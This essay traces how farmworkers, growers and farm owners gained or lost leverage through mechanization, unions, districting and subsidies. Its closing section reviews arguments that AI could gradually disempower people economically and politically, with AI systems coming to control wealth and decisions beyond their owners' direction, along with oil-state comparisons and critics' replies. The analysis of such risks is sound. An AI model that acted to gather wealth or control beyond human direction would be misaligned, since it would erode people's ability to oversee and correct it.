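Dinuba also had twice as many churches as Arvin and more than twice as many civic and social organizations. More than half of Dinuba's breadwinners were farmers, business owners or white-collar workers, who mostly expected to stay. In Arvin, less than a fifth were. Most people there followed seasonal work, and many of the large operators lived elsewhere. Wage workers had little say in either town. When Dinuba's Chamber of Commerce met to plan for the years after the war, no organization existed to speak for farmworkers.

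Farming was highly commercial and mechanized around both towns, so the comparison is about farm size, and it is relevant to machines only because machines tend to make farms larger. Hayes and Olmstead (1984), in *Farm Size and Community Quality*, concluded that the towns had developed in very different economic and geographic settings, which makes the effect of farm size harder to isolate than Goldschmidt believed. They accepted that large farms might still harm communities but thought this pair of towns was poor evidence for it.

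Researchers have since tested the idea in many other places. *The community effects of industrialized farming* (Lobao and Stofferahn, 2007) reviewed 51 studies. Twenty-nine found mostly harmful effects, 13 found some and nine found none. Five of the seven case studies found mostly harm, but only 12 of the 27 studies that compared places statistically did. A simple count gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and Lobao and Stofferahn had both been expert witnesses in lawsuits over state limits on corporate farming. *Effect of farm structure on rural community well-being* (Park and Deller, 2021) used seven measures of well-being in rural counties across the country and got conflicting results. It concluded that a shift to fewer, larger farms does not necessarily harm a community.

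One reason for the weak results is that most rural places no longer depend on farming. *The Changing Relationship between Farm and Non-Farm Economies* (Deller 2024) reports that only 22.4 percent of nonmetropolitan counties do. It also describes a 1988 study of the Great Plains by Gilles and Dalecki, in which communities with more hired farmworkers did worse, while the number of large farms made no difference. If that is right, a machine could improve a county's averages just by driving its poorest residents away, as probably happened in the Mississippi Delta.

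The reaction to Goldschmidt's work is better evidence of growers' political influence than the comparison is. He began the research to help judge a legal limit on farm acreage, which large landowners opposed. Lobao and Stofferahn recount that the USDA at first suppressed his report and that opponents publicly burned it in California.

Goldschmidt wanted farmworkers to have a minimum wage, unemployment insurance and a legal right to organize. He expected these protections to speed up mechanization, since growers would no longer have such cheap labor. But he thought mechanization need not cause distress if other jobs were plentiful.

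### A union that used shoppers' leverage

The choppers who struck in Mississippi in 1965 were losing their work to weedkillers. California's table grape pickers also struck that year, but growers had no machine to replace them, and workers still pick table grapes by hand. The pickers could in principle ruin a grower at harvest. An article from Oxford University Press argues that growers had protected themselves by recruiting poor immigrants who lacked the political rights of other Americans. As in the cotton South, employers who badly needed workers had sought people who could not easily make demands.

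About 800 Filipino workers began the grape strike, and 2,000 Mexican workers soon joined, according to the publisher's account of Ganz (2009), *Why David Sometimes Wins*. The organization that grew out of the strike, led by Cesar Chavez and Dolores Huerta, became the United Farm Workers (UFW). In 1966 the union won table grape harvesters a raise from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour, according to a report by the economist Philip Martin for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a group that favors lower immigration. Overall, farm wages had not risen faster in the states that lost the most braceros than elsewhere, so the union probably accounted for much of the grape harvesters' 40 percent raise.

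Strikes still put little pressure on growers, who could hire other people who needed the money, so the union asked shoppers to stop buying grapes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grower sells $1 million of grapes at a profit of $100,000. If he finds replacements for the strikers, the strike costs him little. But if a boycott cuts his sales by a tenth after he has paid for the crop, he loses his whole profit, and neither new pickers nor a harvesting machine would bring the customers back.

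A boycott puts pressure on employers by withholding purchases instead of labor. Farmworkers bought few of the grapes, so they depended on the sympathy of people in distant cities. *A Moveable Feast* (2013), an article on the boycott, concludes that the union could not have won its 1970 contracts without it. The boycott is good evidence that workers can win concessions even when employers could replace them with other workers. It doesn't show that they could do so after a machine had taken their jobs, because growers still needed people to pick the grapes.

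Federal labor law still excluded farmworkers, so the union also needed help from the state. In 1975 California passed the Agricultural Labor Relations Act, which protected farmworkers' right to organize and created a board to oversee union elections. By early 1978 the UFW had signed more than 100 contracts under the Act, according to the union's account in *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* (The Nation). Wells and Villarejo (2004) argue that scholars of the movement have given too much credit to favorable conditions and too little to the workers' own strategy.

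The union later shrank from about 70,000 represented workers at its height to about 10,000 across four states by March 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. California alone has hundreds of thousands of farmworkers. Across all industries in the state, unions represented 16.3 percent of workers in 2024, according to the labor research institute UCLA IRLE (2025).

Machines explain only part of the decline, since many of the union's main crops still need hand labor. Armando Ibarra, a labor scholar quoted by Newsday, points to the general decline of American unions and to farmworkers' difficulty in getting legal immigration status. Chavez's biographer Miriam Pawel says the union clung to his legacy and paid too little attention to basic labor issues. The Supreme Court also made organizing harder in 2021, when it ruled six to three that California could not give organizers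 access to farms without compensating the owners (Modern Farmer, *No Union Recruiting on California Farms, US Supreme Court Decides*, 2021).

### Who gained from the tomato harvester

Tomato pickers had no comparable union when growers switched to machines in the 1960s. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California (UC) had developed the harvester and a tomato to suit it, largely with public money. According to the UFW, harvest jobs in processing tomatoes fell from 50,000 in 1964 to 18,000 in 1972. They rose to 27,000 by 1976 because growers planted more tomatoes. Electronic sorters then threatened most of the remaining jobs, since a harvester that had needed fifteen to twenty workers could now run with two to six.

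Small growers lost out too. Carlisle-Cummins, in an article for UC Davis, writes that more than four fifths of the state's 5,000 tomato growers went out of business within five years. But De Janvry, LeVeen and Runsten counted only 1,072 growers in 1964 and 845 in 1975. The farms clearly became larger, but the number that disappeared seems uncertain.

Bruce Hartsough, a UC Davis engineer quoted in the university's *Tomato industry saviors*, argues that the harvester created more jobs than it destroyed, because cheaper harvesting let the industry expand and added work in fields, trucks and canneries. Sarig, Thompson and Brown, in an earlier paper for the Center for Immigration Studies, report that California's output rose from 2.3 million tons in the early 1960s to more than 10 million around 2000, while labor use fell from 13.5 million hours to 3.8 million. Those hours appear to cover only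 the harvest, so Hartsough could be right about total employment. But pickers who lost harvest jobs in 1966 did not necessarily get the new jobs, such as driving trucks.

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated a gross return to society of around 1,000 percent on the money spent developing the harvester, or about $10 for every dollar. The net return was still very favorable after they subtracted the cost of compensating displaced workers for lost wages.

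Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine saves growers and consumers $10 million while displaced pickers lose $4 million in wages. The winners could repay the pickers in full and still be $6 million better off. Economists often treat this as evidence that a change is worthwhile, but it doesn't help the pickers unless someone pays them. According to Schmitz and Seckler, the tomato pickers got no compensation because they were unorganized, so no one demanded it.

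The UFW's later experience suggests that a union might not have been enough. The UFW first tried to protect displaced workers through its contracts, but growers who agreed had trouble competing with those who had not. A statewide rule would have solved that problem. In 1977 Assemblyman Art Torres introduced two bills for this purpose. One would have required a study of the social effects before public money went to mechanization research, and the other would have taxed those who profited from machines to support the workers the machines displaced. Both bills failed in committee.

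In February 1978 the union told the Regents, the university's governing board, that it did not oppose mechanization but wanted the university to help the people who lost their jobs. By the union's count, 69.5 percent of the university's mechanization research money in 1975–76 came from the state's general fund and only 6.5 percent from the farm industry. The union counted another 17.6 percent as public money, although it came from marketing orders, which growers pay into under government rules. James Kendrick, the university's vice president for agriculture, replied that it was not the university's role to "compensate losers among conflicting societal interests".

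The union also argued that consumers had not benefited, because the price of canned tomatoes had risen 111 percent since 1964 while food prices in general had risen 90 percent. That comparison doesn't establish whether consumers benefited, because canned tomatoes might have cost even more without the harvester, and their price also depends on the costs of cans, fuel and processing.

### The lawsuit against the university

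In 1979 several farmworkers and the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers and the rural poor, sued the university. They argued that its research favored big agribusiness at the expense of small farmers, workers and consumers. *Setback for Research*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, noted that some of the early suspicions, such as conflicts of interest among researchers, were never proved.

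The surviving claim rested on the Hatch Act of 1887, which provides federal money for farm research. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ordered the university to set up a process for weighing the interests of everyone the law was meant to help, with small family farmers first. Gary Morrison, a lawyer for the university, told the Los Angeles Times that such interference would politicize research (*UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*).

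An appeals court reversed the order in May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, Presiding Justice Low (1989) wrote that the Hatch Act never mentions small family farmers and requires no such process. When a law didn't address a question, courts at the time generally accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, and the USDA had approved the university's existing reviews. Congress had also passed separate laws to support research for small farms, which suggested that it had not meant the Hatch Act for that purpose.

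Even a victory would have done little for farmworkers. Federal money made up only 3 percent of the research station's budget, and the 1987 order put small farmers first. The order also dealt with the university's choice of research, so it would not have compensated anyone who had already lost a job.

### Why other crops did not follow tomatoes

Around 1970, a study for the US Department of Labor predicted that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. *Labor's Dwindling Harvest*, a 1978 study of California, more cautiously predicted that machines would eliminate at least 38,126 peak harvest jobs there by 1982 and perhaps as many as 128,176 by 1987. Instead, mechanization of the fruit and vegetable harvest largely stalled around 1980.

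Sarig and colleagues put much of the blame for the decline in research on Bob Bergland, the secretary of agriculture, who said in 1979 that he would not fund projects that reduced the need for farm labor. They also blame a plentiful supply of workers, many of them in the country illegally. The supply of workers seems the stronger explanation. When Florida's citrus growers faced cheap imports and a shortage of pickers in 1995, they themselves paid for a large harvesting research program. California's growers could presumably have done the same in the 1980s if they had needed machines badly enough. The lawsuit may have discouraged some researchers, but Martin dates the decline to the 1970s, and the plaintiffs did not sue until the end of that decade.

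Many crops were also hard to mechanize. A machine can strip a field of canning tomatoes in one pass, but lettuce and strawberries ripen unevenly, and machines can bruise peaches, which shoppers then won't buy. Around 2000, about 45 fruit and vegetable crops still had no practical harvesting machine.

The slowdown preserved jobs without giving workers much bargaining power. According to Martin, immigration kept hourly farm pay at about half of nonfarm pay until the 2008–09 recession. The union had won better terms for its members, but higher wages and union activity had also encouraged growers and universities to look for machines. California's farmworkers therefore had no institution that both protected their jobs and gave them a share of the gains from mechanization.

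### Guest workers, enforcement and robots

Farm pay rose faster than other pay after migration from Mexico slowed, reaching almost 60 percent of the nonfarm average in 2019. Growers responded partly by hiring more guest workers through the federal H-2A program, which provides temporary visas for seasonal farm jobs. In early 2024 Martin estimated that H-2A workers made up about 10 percent of the farm workforce and expected their share to pass the braceros' peak of 20 percent if the trend continued. About half of the workers on crop farms were unauthorized immigrants.

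An H-2A visa ties workers to the employer who brought them, so they can't easily threaten to leave for a better-paying farm. In 2026 the UFW was in federal court challenging Trump administration rules that make these workers cheaper to hire. The union says the rules will push down wages for American farmworkers. Cheaper guest workers would also give growers less reason to buy machines. The union's president, Teresa Romero, told Newsday that many farmworkers were afraid to stand up for their rights because of immigration enforcement. Deportations could make labor scarcer, but workers who are afraid to complain would struggle to use that scarcity to win higher pay.

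The union has kept more political influence than its membership would suggest. California has extended overtime pay to farmworkers and now requires shade and paid breaks in hot weather, though some employers ignore the heat rules. In 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law giving farmworkers more ways to vote in union elections, after President Biden pressed him to. Since then, workers at eight sites have unionized with the UFW, while large farm companies have fought the law in court. Farmworkers still have no federal right to organize.

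Machines now harvest about 90 percent of California's wine grapes, and engineers are developing robots that use cameras and AI to find and pick ripe apples. In 2024, Martin expected people to keep picking most strawberries for another decade, but earlier forecasts about farm machines have often been wrong.

A simpler machine, a conveyor belt that runs in front of strawberry pickers so that they walk less and fill more boxes, has already caused a dispute. Suppose a picker earns $2 a box and the belt raises her output from ten boxes an hour to twelve. If the grower keeps the same rate, her pay rises from $20 an hour to $24. If he cuts the rate by a sixth, she still earns $20 and he keeps the whole gain. Disagreements over how much to cut the rate have slowed the spread of the belts in northern California, where growers still need people to pick the fruit.

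## Legislative records: how farm owners kept influence as their numbers fell

The growers who employ those strawberry pickers belong to a small minority. About 35 percent of Americans lived on farms in 1910, and about 1 percent in 2000. Yet the USDA expected the government to pay farms $43.6 billion directly in 2026, according to Good's *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline* (2026). That averages about $23,000 per farm across the country's roughly 1.9 million farms, though many get nothing.

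The population shares below come from the FDIC's *Proportional Size of the U.S. Farming Community, 1900-2000*. The farm operator counts come from the nearest farm census, as given in *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997*. The payments come from USDA accounts and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Share of Americans living on farms | Farm operators | Direct federal payments to farmers |
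|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 34.9% | 6.4 million | none |
| 1920 | 30.1% | 6.5 million | none |
| 1930 | 24.9% | 6.3 million | none |
| 1940 | 23.2% | 6.1 million | $0.7 billion |
| 1950 | 15.3% | 5.4 million | $0.3 billion |
| 1960 | 8.7% | 3.7 million | $0.7 billion |
| 1970 | 4.8% | 2.7 million | $3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 2.7% | 2.2 million | $1.3 billion |
| 1990 | 1.9% | 1.9 million | $9.3 billion |
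| 2000 | 1.1% | 1.9 million | $23 billion |

After adjusting for inflation, farmers received about two and a half times as much in payments in 2000 as in 1940, and there were fewer than a third as many of them. Payments rise and fall with crop prices, so no single year is typical.

The rural share of the population fell much more slowly than the farm share. The USDA's Economic Research Service puts the rural share at 60 percent in 1900, 26 percent in 1970 and 21 percent in 2000, when only about one in twenty rural Americans lived on a farm. Rural districts could therefore keep electing politicians who defended farm programs after most of the farmers had gone.

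### Rules that preserved rural seats

A state that loses people can lose House seats, as Mississippi did, but it keeps its two senators. In 1970 farm people made up at least a tenth of the population in 13 states, led by the Dakotas with about a quarter each. Those states elected 26 of the 100 senators, while less than 5 percent of Americans lived on farms.

It is less clear how much money unequal representation brought. *Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2000) cites two 1990s studies of the Senate and federal spending. One found that unequal representation had a very large effect on where the money went, and the other found a small and uncertain effect.

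The House was slow to adjust too. The 1920 census was the first in which most Americans lived in towns and cities, and rural members resisted the loss of seats that should have followed. Congress could not agree on a new distribution, so the one based on the 1910 census stayed in place until the 1932 election.

Many state legislatures stopped redrawing their own districts. Tennessee's had last done so in 1901. Florida's deadlocked several times in the 1940s and 1950s, which left boundaries from the 1920s in place. Redrawing the districts would have required members from shrinking counties to vote to abolish their own seats, and they could keep those seats by doing nothing. In 1946 the Supreme Court declined to intervene in a similar dispute over congressional districts in Illinois.

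Seniority, which decided who chaired committees in Congress, helped rural members who held safe seats. Jamie Whitten, who represented part of the Mississippi Delta, ran the House subcommittee on farm spending for most of the years from 1949 to 1992. A chair could stop a bill by never holding a hearing on it. But Ansolabehere and colleagues note that earlier studies generally found no significant extra spending in the districts of committee chairs. Seniority was probably more useful for protecting farm programs than for bringing money to a member's own district. Chairs also became less secure in 1975, when House Democrats removed three of them, including the head of the Agriculture Committee.

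### A lobby, a price floor and a bargain over food stamps

Farmers founded the American Farm Bureau Federation in 1919. It grew out of county bureaus that worked with government agents who taught farmers new methods. Members got advice, and later insurance and cheaper supplies. Their dues also paid for a lobby in Washington. Olson used the Farm Bureau as an example of how a large group can organize by offering its members something besides politics.

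In 1921 senators from both parties met at the Farm Bureau's Washington office and agreed to vote together on farm bills. This **farm bloc** helped pass laws that regulated meatpackers and grain trading and protected farm cooperatives from antitrust suits. It did not win price supports, even though farmers had a good lobby and more than a quarter of Americans then lived on farms. Congress twice passed a plan to raise crop prices by selling the surplus abroad, but President Coolidge vetoed it in 1927 and 1928.

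Farmers got price supports in 1933, after the Depression had ruined many of them and a new president had taken office. Besides paying landowners to plant less, the government began lending them money against stored crops. In a hypothetical example, a farmer borrows $500 against 1,000 bushels of corn, or 50 cents a bushel. If the price rises to 60 cents, he sells the corn and repays the loan. If it falls to 35 cents, he gives the government the corn and keeps the $500, which is $150 more than the corn would have sold for.

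These programs were hard to end. Laws from 1938 and 1949 are still in force underneath the newer ones, and if Congress lets a farm bill expire without extending it, the old supports eventually return, at price levels that would be far too expensive to support today. This gives even members who dislike farm subsidies a reason to pass a new bill. The Commodity Credit Corporation, created in 1933 to make the crop loans, also still exists. In October 2026 the USDA used the corporation's powers to offer farmers $8 billion, according to Salina Post's *Details on $8 billion in relief from USDA for farmers* (2026), without a new vote in Congress.

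By the 1960s, farm-state members of Congress needed allies in the cities. In April 1964 the House passed a wheat and cotton bill and the Food Stamp Act on the same day, after supporters of each had traded votes. Congress put the two programs into a single farm bill in 1973. Suppose, for example, that 100 of the 435 House members care mainly about farm subsidies and 150 care mainly about food stamps. Neither group can pass its bill alone, but if both vote for a combined bill, it gets 250 votes and needs 218.

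Republicans have tested this bargain twice. In 2013 the House passed a farm bill without food stamps, but the final 2014 law included both farm programs and food stamps. In 2025 Congress raised farm supports in a budget law that also cut food stamps and moved part of their cost to the states. Republicans could pass that law without Democratic votes because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

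An ordinary farm bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. In August 2026, the Senate Agriculture Committee rejected one. *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing* (Roll Call, 2026) attributes the rejection to a dispute over states' share of food stamp costs. The parties had reached agreements on farm policy itself, according to *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee* (Heller, 2026). In September, the committee approved a bill 12 to 11, with the parties still divided (Zaks, 2026, *After Tense Markup, Farm Bill’s True Test Awaits on the Senate Floor*).

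In December negotiators released a bipartisan text that would delay one of the new food stamp costs for states by two years. Zaks (2026) writes in *NSAC Responds to Release of Final Farm Bill Text* that the bill would be the first full farm bill since 2018. The delay looks like partly a concession to win Democratic votes, though the text alone can't prove that. If so, farm owners still depend partly on members of Congress who care more about food stamps than farm support. But farm owners received tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and 2026 without a new farm bill, so they depend on the bargain less than they used to.

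### What happened when courts equalized the districts

Voters from Tennessee's cities brought *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear complaints about unequal districts. Two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Court required districts for both houses of every state legislature to have roughly equal populations. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote, "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres." Another 1964 ruling applied the same principle to US House districts within each state.

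Judges imposed this change from outside, which makes it a good natural experiment. Counties that lost seats kept the same land and largely the same crops. If their influence had come only from their economic importance, they should have kept receiving as much state money as before.

Ansolabehere and colleagues measured representation with an index, calculated as a county's legislative seats per person divided by the state average. If a state has 40 seats for 2 million people, it has 2 seats per 100,000. A county of 100,000 people with 3 seats then has an index of 1.5, which means it has 50 percent more seats than its fair share.

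In 1960 the average county's index was 1.65. The average was 3.83 in Florida and 3.54 in California, where the state senate largely represented counties regardless of population. It was 1.50 in Tennessee and 1.07 in New Hampshire. The average county was overrepresented because most counties had few people, but most Americans were underrepresented, since 71 percent of them lived in the quarter of counties with the lowest index.

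The study examines how much money states gave to all local governments in each of about 3,000 counties, for purposes such as schools, roads and welfare. It compares the average for 1957 and 1962, before the rulings took effect, with the average for 1977 and 1982. The comparison is within states and adjusts for poverty, income and voter turnout.

Before the rulings, counties with more seats per person also received more state money per person. In Florida, seats per person alone accounted for 83 percent of the variation in this money between counties. By 1980, the counties' seats per person from before the rulings accounted for only 23 percent of the variation there, and across the country they had little connection with state money, particularly outside the South. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that the connection lasted longer in the South because rural Democrats still dominated many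 legislatures.

The strongest evidence is how each county's share of state money changed as its representation changed. Doubling a county's seats per person raised its share by about 12.5 percent, based on an estimated elasticity of 0.17 (2^0.17 ≈ 1.125). Ansolabehere and colleagues describe the increase as almost 20 percent, which is more than their estimate implies. The relationship was positive in 47 of the 48 states they studied, and controlling for population growth, race and party hardly changed the result.

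They also estimated that if the old districts had survived, by 1980 people in the most overrepresented twentieth of counties would each have received $268 more a year in 1999 dollars, and people in the most underrepresented twentieth about $87 less. Adding up the gains gives a total shift of about $7 billion a year, but adding up the losses gives only about $4.4 billion. The two totals should match because the calculation assumes that total spending stayed the same, so the $7 billion is a rough figure.

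The losses equal about 10 percent of what overrepresented counties would otherwise have received, and nearly 30 percent in the extreme cases. This is probably the best available measure of how much rural influence came from the rules alone. But it covers only about a fifth of state revenue, because nobody recorded where most of the rest went. Another study, *The Last Shall Be Last*, confirmed the effect on spending using legislative districts instead of counties.

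Earlier researchers had mostly missed the effect because they looked for changes in a state's total spending, which equal districts barely affected. Cities tended to vote Democratic and suburbs Republican, and both had been short of seats, so the party balance often stayed about the same. Suburbs often had even fewer seats for their population than cities did. For example, the city of Baltimore had three times as many votes per person as neighboring Baltimore County.

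Growers kept some influence in state politics after districts were equalized. California's legislature rejected the two bills on farm mechanization in 1977, about ten years after the state equalized its districts. But the legislature had also passed the law protecting farmworkers' unions in 1975, when its districts were already equal.

The effect on federal farm support is harder to see. Direct payments rose fivefold between 1960 and 1970, while the number of operators fell by about a quarter. If support had depended mainly on unequal districts, support per farm should have fallen after the rulings. But part of the rise came from Congress replacing high price supports with payments, most of the new district maps were only a few years old by 1970, and Senate representation did not change. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a 1988 study that found federal policy shifted away from rural areas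 after the rulings, so unequal House districts probably had some effect.

### Who received the money

The state money that Ansolabehere and colleagues traced went to local governments, so the losers included rural schools and small towns as well as farm owners. Farmworkers' children used those schools too. Unequal districts had given these places extra political weight, but residents who could not vote had little say over how it was used. *The Last Shall Be Last* found that districts with more immigrants received significantly less money, even after accounting for other differences.

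Federal farm payments go more directly to the people who run farms. In 2018 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, and China taxed American crops in return. The US government then compensated growers, mostly those who grew five field crops. Jares and Malhotra (2024), in *Policy Impact and Voter Mobilization*, found that the payment formula was far more generous for some crops than for others. Officials estimated how much less of each crop China would buy and divided that loss by the whole American harvest. But growers lost money through lower prices, which also depended on whether they could find other buyers.

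| Value of crop before the tariffs | Loss from lower prices | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of soybeans | $9,100 | $16,500 |
| $100,000 of cotton | $1,500 | $9,200 |
| $100,000 of wheat | $2,500 | $2,800 |
| $100,000 of corn | $2,900 | $300 |

Farmers had planted nearly all of these crops before China announced its tariffs, so they could not have chosen them to get a better payment. Jares and Malhotra used these chance differences in payment to study more than 165,000 voters. Farmers who did better out of the program were hardly more likely to vote in the 2018 midterm elections or donate to campaigns. In a survey of Midwestern farmers, those who did better were more likely to call the program helpful, so they had noticed the difference.

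The government gave some of its most loyal supporters more than they had lost, and the extra money had almost no effect on whether they voted. Farm owners do not seem to have won this money by threatening not to vote. Politicians may have believed that generous payments would increase turnout, or they may have wanted to protect seats in farm states. Jares and Malhotra compared larger and smaller payments, so they can't show what would have happened if farmers had received nothing. They found that farmers affected by the trade war became more politically active than the general public, whether or not the payments exceeded their losses.

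The payments of 2025 and 2026 were larger. The government had authorized $10 billion in an earlier round of aid, according to AgWeb's *Farm CPA Estimates Per-Acre Bridge Payment Rates*. In December 2025 USDA (2025) announced another $12 billion, including $11 billion for the Farmer Bridge Assistance program. The $8 billion Harvest Fuel Relief program, announced in October 2026, was for farmers facing high diesel prices. ABC News' *Trump administration promises US farmers $15 billion in weeks before the midterms* (2026) links farmers' higher costs largely to the president's tariffs and the war in Iran. At least $5 billion of the $15 billion was in guaranteed loans, which borrowers have to repay.

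Both programs pay by the acre. All Ag News' *USDA Details Farmer Bridge Assistance Payment Rates* gives the Bridge rates as $44.36 for corn and $30.88 for soybeans. The fuel rates are $11.70 and $7.47, according to The Farmer's Exchange's *Fuel Relief Payments Announced* (2026). A farm that planted half its land in each crop in both years would qualify for these amounts.

| Size of farm | Farmer Bridge | Fuel relief | Total |
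|---|---|---|---|
| 100 acres | $3,762 | $959 | $4,721 |
| 500 acres | $18,810 | $4,793 | $23,603 |
| 4,000 acres | $150,480 | $38,340 | $188,820 |

The largest farm in the table falls just under the Bridge program's limit of $155,000 per producer, set out in the Farm Service Agency's *Farmer Bridge Assistance (FBA) Program*. Producers with average incomes above $900,000 get nothing, and the limit applies to each person or legal entity, according to AgInfo's *Farmer Bridge Assistance*. A large farm with several owners may therefore be able to collect more than $155,000. As of early December, the USDA had not announced a limit for the fuel payments.

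One 4,000-acre farm would receive as much as eight 500-acre farms combined, so these programs can keep farms in business without keeping many families, or the stores that depend on them, in the area.

Hired workers cannot claim a payment because they have no planted acres. They may benefit indirectly if aid saves their employer from bankruptcy, but the main beneficiaries grow crops such as corn, soybeans and wheat, which need few hired workers because machines do most of the work. Growers of fruit and vegetables, who employ many more people, were still waiting in December to learn what they would get from the fuel program. The rates announced by then would use only about $2.5 billion of the $8 billion.

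### Were farm owners still needed?

One could object that farm owners kept their influence because they were still needed. Machines replaced their horses and hired hands, but the owners still had the land and produced the country's food. If so, their example offers little reassurance to people who neither own land nor produce food.

Part of this is clearly right. Unlike cotton pickers replaced by machines, landowners had an income that did not depend on selling their labor, and they could sell or rent out their land if they gave up farming.

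Producing food gave farm owners limited leverage because there were so many of them and they produced so much. When some Midwestern farmers tried to raise prices in 1932 by refusing to ship food and blocking roads, other farmers kept selling. A year later the government began paying farmers to grow less, so it was unlikely to have feared losing their crops. The country needed farms, but not all six million of them, and the government could have let many more go bankrupt while others bought the land.

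Black farm owners are a harder case for the objection, because owning land and growing food did not bring them the influence that white owners had. In much of the South they could not vote until the 1960s, and the farm agencies favored their white neighbors. Between 1920 and 1997 the number of Black farm operators fell 98 percent, from 926,000 to 18,000, while the number of white operators fell 66 percent. Much of the difference comes from the end of sharecropping, since sharecroppers made up a much larger share of Black operators than of white ones. But Black owners also lost land on a large scale, and in 1999 the USDA settled a lawsuit by Black farmers who accused it of discriminating against them in lending.

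The court rulings of the 1960s also suggest that farm owners' usefulness doesn't explain all of their influence. Rural counties lost state money after the rulings even though they produced as much food as before. But federal support survived, and these records can't show how much of that was due to land and food and how much to the Senate, the Farm Bureau and the bargain over food stamps. White farm owners had all of these advantages, while hired farmworkers had almost none, even though growers needed their labor at every harvest until machines replaced it.

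## Arguments and early data on AI and human economic leverage

White farm owners kept much of their influence after their numbers collapsed, partly because they still had land and votes. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would preserve as much influence for people in general if AI could do nearly all of their work. Critics have found gaps in their argument, and the economic data from 2026 mostly concern its early steps.

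### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and by Kulveit and colleagues' figures, about 60 percent of output has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore need people both as workers and as customers. Someone who loses her job to AI can no longer strike, and once her income falls, companies have less reason to make what she wants.

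Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks too. In a simplified example based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If that is right, rising pay would not show that workers are safe.

Some of the pressure to replace workers with AI comes from rules that apply only to people. An employer has to pay payroll taxes and at least the minimum wage for a human worker, but faces few similar costs for AI. Students and companies that expect AI to take over a skill will also invest less in learning or teaching it, which makes AI the better choice sooner.

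Culture and government also depend on people. Beliefs that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out because only living people could spread them, but AI could spread such beliefs without human followers. Rulers rely on soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order. AI could take over much of their work, and better surveillance would make protests easier to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use the profits from replacing workers to lobby against limits on AI, much as tobacco companies once lobbied and advertised to protect their sales. This could keep governments from correcting an economy that no longer serves people. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would give citizens more money, but they would depend on the state for it, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Each loss of influence therefore makes the next one harder to prevent,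 even if no AI system is trying to gain power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The assumption matters because people who could still do some essential task better than AI would keep leverage over whoever needed it done. But a pause of a few years would only delay disempowerment, and preventing it would require progress to stop permanently while important work still needed people.

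### Getting richer while losing control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
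|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Income people control | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| People's share | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Price of necessities | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Necessities people could buy | 100 | 200 | 50 |

People in the middle column might have few complaints, since they can buy twice as much as before. But they would be in danger if AI-run businesses later bid up the price of land and energy, as in the last column. By then people would control only a fifth of all income and would have trouble outbidding those businesses.

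Critics are most skeptical of the table's assumption that AI systems control the other 800, either by owning it or by making decisions that their owners no longer really direct.

### Lessons from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is with *rentier states*, which are funded mainly by income from resources such as oil. Their governments have less need to tax citizens, so citizens have less to withhold from them. These governments can also use the resource income to keep the army and powerful families loyal. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position.

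Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has given many citizens a fairly comfortable life. The Gulf monarchies look more like examples of relative disempowerment, because their citizens have material benefits but little say in who governs. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, suggests that such governments could be especially stable, since the benefits win them popular support.

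The evidence that oil harms democracy is mixed. Von Knebel cites research showing that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway, which Irwin and colleagues list as a rentier state, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

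Norway's example is encouraging for countries that are already democracies, but it doesn't test full automation, because the government still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Every oil state has still needed human workers, although several have relied heavily on foreign workers who can't vote.

Von Knebel gives another reason why oil and dictatorship often go together. Owners can't move an oil field, so they have more to fear from voters who might tax it than owners of movable wealth do. Von Knebel expects AI wealth to pose a similar problem. But Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies can shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of their software. If so, AI owners may have less reason to fear elections than oil owners do, though voters would also find it harder to get a share of the money.

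### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts much of their case. Its author agrees that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value, and that power could pass to a small group of investors, executives and officials, but doubts that this group would also lose control.

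The reasoning is that people own the companies and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

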